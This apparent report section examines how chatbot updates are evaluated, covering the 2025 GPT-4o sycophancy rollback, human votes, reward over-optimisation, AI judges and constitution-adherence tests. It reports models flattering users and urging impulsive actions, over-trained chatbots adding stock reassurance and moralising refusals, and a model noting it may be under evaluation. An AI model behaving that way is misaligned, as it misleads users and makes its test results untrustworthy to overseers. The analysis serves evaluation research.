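Requests from real users don't guarantee a valid test. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

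OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked mostly good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

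Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results from users over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Ratings of the same kind were also part of the test, so the test could partly confirm that training had worked as designed but was unlikely to show that the design was wrong. Anthropic's April 2022 votes were similarly used for both training and testing.

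The users may have been right about what they liked. Someone who is angry with a colleague may enjoy hearing that the anger is justified, and give the answer a thumbs-up before sending an email they will regret. The vote can't reflect that regret because it is cast before the email is sent. Collecting votes from more users, or from more typical ones, wouldn't fix this.

OpenAI announced several changes:

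- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when user comparisons look good.
- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight in the decision.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the approval process.
- Some users may be able to try a new version early and give direct feedback.
- The company will improve its tests of whether models follow its Model Spec, a document that describes how they should behave.

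These are sensible responses, but the episode is only one case, and it is well known because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. It also gives no win rates, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the faulty version.

### Votes and the constitution

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so users had favoured a version that broke the company's written rules. Constitutional training has the same problem. A developer uses it to make a chatbot follow a constitution, but the raters vote on helpfulness and harmlessness, so a version can win both votes without following the constitution any better.

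In their study of the public's constitution, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures how well the models follow their principles, and they looked for signs of this in sample answers instead. For example, they gave both models one of the public's principles, which favours the response least likely to contain information that isn't known with high confidence to be valid. The model trained on the public's constitution agreed with the principle, while the other said that it didn't make value judgements. This suggests that training had some effect, but a chatbot can endorse a principle in conversation and ignore it when answering a medical question.

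Raters' tastes may even conflict with a principle. A chatbot that followed the principle about confidence would often have to say it wasn't sure, and Hosking and colleagues found that people give cautious answers lower scores. Another of the public's principles is that answers should be clear and concise, and a chatbot that followed it might lose votes from people who prefer longer ones. A developer who saw the win rate fall could wrongly conclude that the constitution had made the chatbot worse.

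Even when raters like the behaviour a principle calls for, their votes may not show whether a model follows it, because most principles apply to only a few conversations. In an invented test of 1,000 comparisons, 35 involve a principle about disability that version B always follows and version A always ignores. Raters choose B in 28 of those 35. If the other 965 comparisons split evenly, B wins 51 per cent overall. By the earlier formula, a test would need about 18,000 independent votes to detect that difference reliably.

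Researchers can test adherence more directly by writing messages where a particular principle applies and checking each answer against it, usually with an AI judge. They still have to decide what following the constitution means when two principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model.

### What votes can still measure

Defenders of human comparisons can still argue that votes measure something no list of rules captures. Bai and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2022, when they expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down or automate. Most people can tell a kind refusal from a cold one, but few could write a rule that separates them.

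The PRISM study provides some evidence for this. Chen and colleagues designed a measurable text feature to represent each quality participants said they cared about. People who prioritised a quality didn't, on average, favour answers with more of the matching feature, but they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. They were evidently responding to something the simple text measures missed, though the results are averages over many raters and cover only 21 models.

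The person who wrote the message also knows what they meant by it. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons in *Search Arena*, and the experts agreed with the original users 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement must reflect mistakes by users. But if someone asks for a restaurant and wants a quiet one without saying so, an expert who prefers the longer list of restaurants hasn't shown that the user chose wrongly.

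Human judgement can also show that a set of rules, or the training based on it, is producing bad results. Human evaluations helped Huang's team correct excessive caution in their early models. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's human testers also noticed something that its automated tests had missed. They had spent a lot of time with the model and could describe a concern in words, which a choice between two answers doesn't allow.

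Pairwise votes are most reliable when the rater is the right person to judge and can do so by reading the answer. They are much less reliable for facts the rater can't check, effects that appear later, and rules the rater has never seen. Bai and colleagues themselves doubted that developers should rely on human feedback to make models honest. A single answer often includes both things the rater can judge and things they can't. A tenant who asks for a letter about a broken boiler can judge whether it is firm enough to send, but probably can't tell whether it states the landlord's legal duties correctly.

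## Human votes compared with preference models and AI judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use automated scores to track most of a training run. Training already computes the reward, so using it adds no cost, and a second preference model or an AI judge adds little. Whether these scores can replace human votes depends partly on whether they are an independent check, meaning that training did not optimise them.

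Training adjusts the chatbot to raise its reward, so a higher reward isn't independent evidence that the chatbot is improving. A separate measure is better only if its mistakes differ from the reward's. If both overrate long answers, both will rise as the answers get longer, even if the answers are no better.

### How the reward can rise while votes fall

Over-optimisation is training that continues to raise a score after the score has stopped tracking what it was meant to measure. It often starts with a sensible preference, such as a human or AI judge preferring a kind reply when a user is distressed. A preference model may learn from such choices the false rule that reassurance improves any answer.

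The chatbot sometimes adds a comforting sentence by chance. Answers with such a sentence get a higher reward, so training makes them more common. This hardly matters at first, because the chatbot also has many real faults to fix. Once the easy ones are fixed, adding another comforting sentence becomes the simplest way to raise the reward.

The figures below are invented and given in preference-model points, with the starting version at zero. In this example, raters ignore a little reassurance, mildly dislike it by the middle of training (a loss of 0.1 points) and find it irritating by the end (a loss of 0.6 points).

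| Stage of training | Points for real improvements | Points for stock reassurance | Win rate over the start, predicted by the reward | Win rate over the start, by human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Early | 0.6 | 0.1 | 67% | 65% |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.5 | 80% | 69% |
| Late | 1.0 | 1.2 | 90% | 60% |

The reward rises throughout training, but the human votes peak in the middle. The late version still beats the starting one, so a developer who compares only those two will think the whole run was a success. But the late version would win only 40 per cent of votes against the middle one.

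### The April 2022 experiments

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by splitting about 140,000 human comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. One model supplied the reward, while the other only scored the chatbot's answers. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other.

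The same thing eventually happened with chatbots of every size tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. The 150,000 figure isn't a general limit, particularly because the chatbots in this experiment could write only 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, per answer.

As mentioned earlier, the two preference models may share errors that this test can't detect, because both learned from the same crowd. A simple model shows how much this matters. Each score is an answer's true quality, Q, plus an error:

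reward = Q + E

check = Q + F

Assume that the reward and the check each equal an answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and the two errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to quality. If training selects for high-reward answers until the average reward has risen by 2 points, true quality rises by 1 point. The check rises by 1 + c points, where c is the correlation between the two errors.

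If c is 0, the check rises by 1 point and shows that half the apparent gain was false. If c is 0.5, it rises by 1.5 points and reveals only half of the exaggeration. If c is 1, it rises by 2 points, as much as the reward, and reveals none of the exaggeration.

In the stricter test, with crowdworkers' votes, Bai and colleagues found that the scores did rise considerably over a run, so the training worked. But the reward had predicted a much larger rise. To find out why, the researchers worked out the scores in four ways:

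| Score | Conversations used | How the score was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the reward | Held-out prompts from earlier data | Preference model's average score |
| Average score in the human test | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Preference model's average score |
| Preference model's choices | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Preference model picks a winner in each pair |
| Human votes | Crowdworkers' test conversations | Crowdworkers pick a winner in each pair |

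A significant part of the gap disappeared when the test conversations replaced the held-out prompts, although the chatbots and the preference model were the same. The held-out prompts contained answers from older models. In the test conversations, the two competing versions had written all the earlier answers, and mixing their answers in the same transcript may have made the versions look more alike.

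The researchers had also suspected that differences in score might not be additive. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the model predicts that A will beat C 98 per cent of the time, which is probably too high. But using the preference model's choice in each pair instead of the average scores made little difference. The remaining gap came from pairs where the preference model and the crowdworkers chose differently. Blaming the whole shortfall on over-optimisation would exaggerate the problem.

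The preference model also predicted votes less accurately for answers from newer models. It matched the crowdworkers' choice 74 per cent of the time for the earliest models, but 67 per cent for the latest chatbots. Some decline is natural, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

To address this, the researchers collected new votes on the latest chatbots' answers and retrained the preference model. In a controlled test, they trained two chatbots for helpfulness, each using about 44,000 human comparisons. One used only early data, and the other used an even mixture of early, intermediate and recent data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. New votes can therefore correct the reward used in training, but votes that a developer has trained on no longer provide an independent check on the result.

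### Over-trained constitutional chatbots

The constitutional chatbots of December 2022 were over-optimised too, even though an AI judge supplied their harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

One symptom was the stock reassurance mentioned earlier. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, a chatbot firmly rejected the idea and explained why. It then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. The rebuttal was fine, but the reassurance was out of place because the user hadn't expressed any distress.

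Another symptom was harshness towards people who asked harmful questions. Both habits could plausibly come from the principles. An AI judge choosing the friendlier of two good refusals may pick the one with a kind word, and a judge choosing the less harmful one may pick the one with the sterner condemnation. Either choice may be reasonable in a single case, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a habit.

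The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory answers. They also found that drawing on sixteen principles gave more robust preference-model scores than using one for every comparison. When the AI judge reasoned in writing, limiting its probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. The researchers judged these changes mostly by their impression of the answers, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

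Pairwise votes aren't especially good at catching stock phrases. A comforting sentence may seem thoughtful the first time a rater sees it, and it becomes annoying only after several conversations. Two late versions from the same run may both use the phrase, in which case it won't affect the vote. Someone who reads fifty answers from one version will notice it quickly.

Reward and human votes can also diverge because the raters' criterion has changed. The human-feedback model learned from raters who rewarded evasive answers, but the raters in the final test had instructions to mark them down. Its preference model could have predicted the earlier raters' votes perfectly and still failed to predict the new ones.

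### How independent the human votes were

For helpfulness, the December test was only partly independent, because the reward was also learned from human comparisons. The new raters came from another company, which guards against the quirks of the original workers but not against tastes that most raters share. If both groups like long answers, training will make the answers longer, and the new raters' votes for them will be counted as progress. The test can show that the chatbot learned to please people like the original raters, but it is poor evidence that their preferences were sound.

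The harmlessness votes were a better check, because the constitutional chatbots' reward used no human labels for harm. The votes and the reward were still not fully independent, since the same researchers wrote the AI judge's principles and the raters' instructions, and anything they overlooked could be missing from both. Language models also learn from human writing, so an AI judge may favor the same confident tone that misleads people.

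An AI judge is least independent when it grades a chatbot that was trained on that judge's decisions. If the judge also applies the same principles as in training, the test largely measures what the chatbot was already rewarded for. Using a judge from another company should help, but it may still make some of the same errors.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested chatbots against the behaviour guidelines that their developers publish, using a model from the same developer as the judge. Companies differed by nearly 20 per cent in how consistently their models met their own guidelines. Averaging the verdicts of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead gave similar scores, so favouritism towards a judge's own company was probably not a large problem. The three judges could still misread the guidelines in the same way, and averaging wouldn't correct that.

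### What AI judges do well

The evidence for AI judges in 2022 came from a test on 438 pairs of answers that Bai and colleagues had written and ranked themselves, about half of them deliberately difficult. Language models approached the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the language models did much better when they reasoned in writing first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the preference models.

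A model can be a better judge than the people it learned from. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model, trained on crowdworkers' votes, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One likely reason is that training on many votes averages out individual mistakes, though it doesn't remove a bias that most voters share.

AI judges are also cheap enough to use on a very large scale. For *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) collected 866,250 verdicts from five AI judges, about 47 times the number of human votes in the constitutional test.

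AI judges can also be fairly consistent. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, GPT-5.2 ranked the same sets of answers five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. The average Kendall's tau between its rankings was 0.776. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 89 per cent of pairs kept their order on average. People in the small study described earlier repeated 68 per cent of their choices after three days, though they were doing a different task and could also call a tie.

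### How well AI judges match human rankings

An AI judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had AI judges compare 22 chatbots on 750 prompts. Two thirds were difficult questions, such as programming problems, and the rest were creative writing. They then compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The middle columns below show the results when the judge compared every pair of chatbots. The last column shows the results when it compared each chatbot with a single baseline, and the range shows how much they varied with the choice of baseline.

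| AI judge | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs of chatbots in the same order | Tau with the worst and best baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 76% | 0.371 to 0.581 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 75% | 0.371 to 0.562 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 71% | 0.276 to 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 71% | 0.200 to 0.505 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 67% | 0.229 to 0.410 |

A random ranking would put about half the pairs in the same order as people. Even the best of these judges reversed about a quarter of them. Using more prompts made the all-pairs results steadier but hardly changed the average agreement with people, so most of the disagreement isn't random noise.

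Errors by the AI judges may not fully explain why their rankings differ from human ones, because the two tests used different prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own messages, while the AI judges were given a fixed set of mostly difficult prompts. A chatbot that is excellent at programming but dull in conversation could rank differently in the two tests even if every judge were perfect. The study also used only open models as judges, and the best commercial ones might do better.

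The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The strongest chatbot, OpenAI's o3, was generally a poor baseline because it beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts couldn't show which of two weaker chatbots was better. With o3 as the baseline, detecting a 55 per cent win rate between two other chatbots would take about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. A developer following Don-Yehiya and colleagues' advice would compare a new version directly with the one it replaces.

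Written principles don't determine which answer a judge will choose. Clifford and colleagues had AI models infer short lists of principles from three sets of human preferences, rather than using a developer's own constitution. In one procedure, an AI judge read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer with the most votes won.

The AI judge matched the original human choice in 64.5 per cent of comparisons and the majority vote matched it in 60.7 per cent, but the two procedures agreed with each other in only 73 per cent. Rewriting vague principles raised their accuracy to 65.5 and 64.6 per cent and their agreement to 78 per cent. They then predicted human choices almost equally well but still differed in more than a fifth of comparisons, which could easily reverse the result between two chatbot versions of similar quality.

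Changing the model that applied the principles had a similar effect. When two different models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73 per cent of the time, whereas a single model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time. Anthropic's current constitution gives reasons as well as rules, which could make it easier to apply consistently, but it also leaves more to judgement.

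### Testing a chatbot against its constitution

Tests of adherence usually use an AI judge too, but the judge only has to decide whether an answer follows a particular principle. This may be easier than deciding which answer people would like.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tested whether training on votes from a more representative group would bring a model closer to the American public's 75 principles. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and ranked the answers of five versions of a Llama model.

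The version trained on votes from 145 people, chosen to match the US adult population, beat the version trained on everyone's votes 61.8 per cent of the time. Another version, trained on everyone's votes but with the votes weighted towards the same population, won 52.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 50.6 to 53.4). By the earlier formula, a human test would need about 4,900 independent votes to detect such a small difference reliably.

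This precision depends on GPT-5.2 interpreting the principles correctly. Because it both wrote the questions and judged the answers, a misreading could affect both. The researchers checked how consistent its judgments were, but they list the automated judge as a limitation and recommend human judging in future work.

In the human check for *Reflect*, GPT-4.1 and 50 participants scored answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed a principle. The researchers compared how much GPT-4.1's scores typically differed from a person's with how much two people's scores differed. They also converted the scores into verdicts on whether an answer violated the principle, counting 1 or 2 as a violation. They concluded that GPT-4.1 was "reasonably consistent" with people.

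It makes sense to compare the AI judge with ordinary human disagreement, because people don't fully agree about principles either. Raw agreement on the simple verdicts should be treated with some caution, though. If nearly all the answers comply, two raters who barely read them will still agree most of the time, which can make both people and AI judges look better than they are.

AI judges can fall short of people even on quite specific requirements. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked whether answers met individual requirements about meaning or about business and legal content. On a sample of 250 answers, its agreement with one expert was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between two experts. The researchers consider the judge highly reliable, but if these figures are simple rates of agreement, it disagreed with the expert three times as often as the other expert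 did. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might agree with experts more often.

A multiple-choice test can be scored without a judge. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, each question has four answers, only one of which complies with the constitution. The researchers added short reflections based on the constitution to a model's training text, either from the beginning or only near the end. Models trained with the reflections from the beginning followed the constitution best, while adding them only near the end had little effect on this test.

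When the researchers tried to trick the models into helping with harmful requests, however, adding the reflections near the end worked at least as well as adding them from the beginning. A developer who tested only for harmlessness under attack could therefore pick a version that follows the constitution less well. The multiple-choice format also has a weakness, because a model may pick the right answer from a list but write something else in conversation.

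### What developers publish now

Anthropic's 2024 model cards included win rates from human raters. In 2026, the company bases its main claims about whether a new version is better aligned largely on automated tests.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported that they showed a low level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes that model as its most aligned so far on an automated behavioural audit. It scored particularly well on adherence to Claude's constitution and cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison.

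These audits can find some of the faults that over-training caused in 2022. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better constitutional adherence than Sonnet 4.6 and much less sycophancy, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These responses resemble the harsh ones from the over-trained constitutional chatbots. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores may not reflect how it treats ordinary users.

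Adherence scores are also closer to the training target than human votes are. Claude uses the constitution to rank possible responses during training. If another Claude model then grades adherence, both may misread the constitution in the same way, and the score would rise without the intended behaviour.

Crowdworkers could not answer many of the questions in a current system card by chatting with the model. Anthropic used a set of internal tests to compare the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, with those of Mythos 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the November card's chapters, which include biological threats, cyber attacks, harmlessness and the safety of AI agents. Preference votes can contribute to the harmlessness chapter, but they can't measure whether a model can break into a network.

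Anthropic still cites people's impressions in its announcements. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. This is a human comparison between versions, but without a win rate it is hard to know how large the improvement was or how many testers noticed it.

Anthropic may still collect human votes between versions, although none of the alignment claims above cites them. A company can use votes to train a model or decide on a release without publishing the results. OpenAI, for example, disclosed many details of its user comparisons for the April 2025 GPT-4o update only after withdrawing the update.
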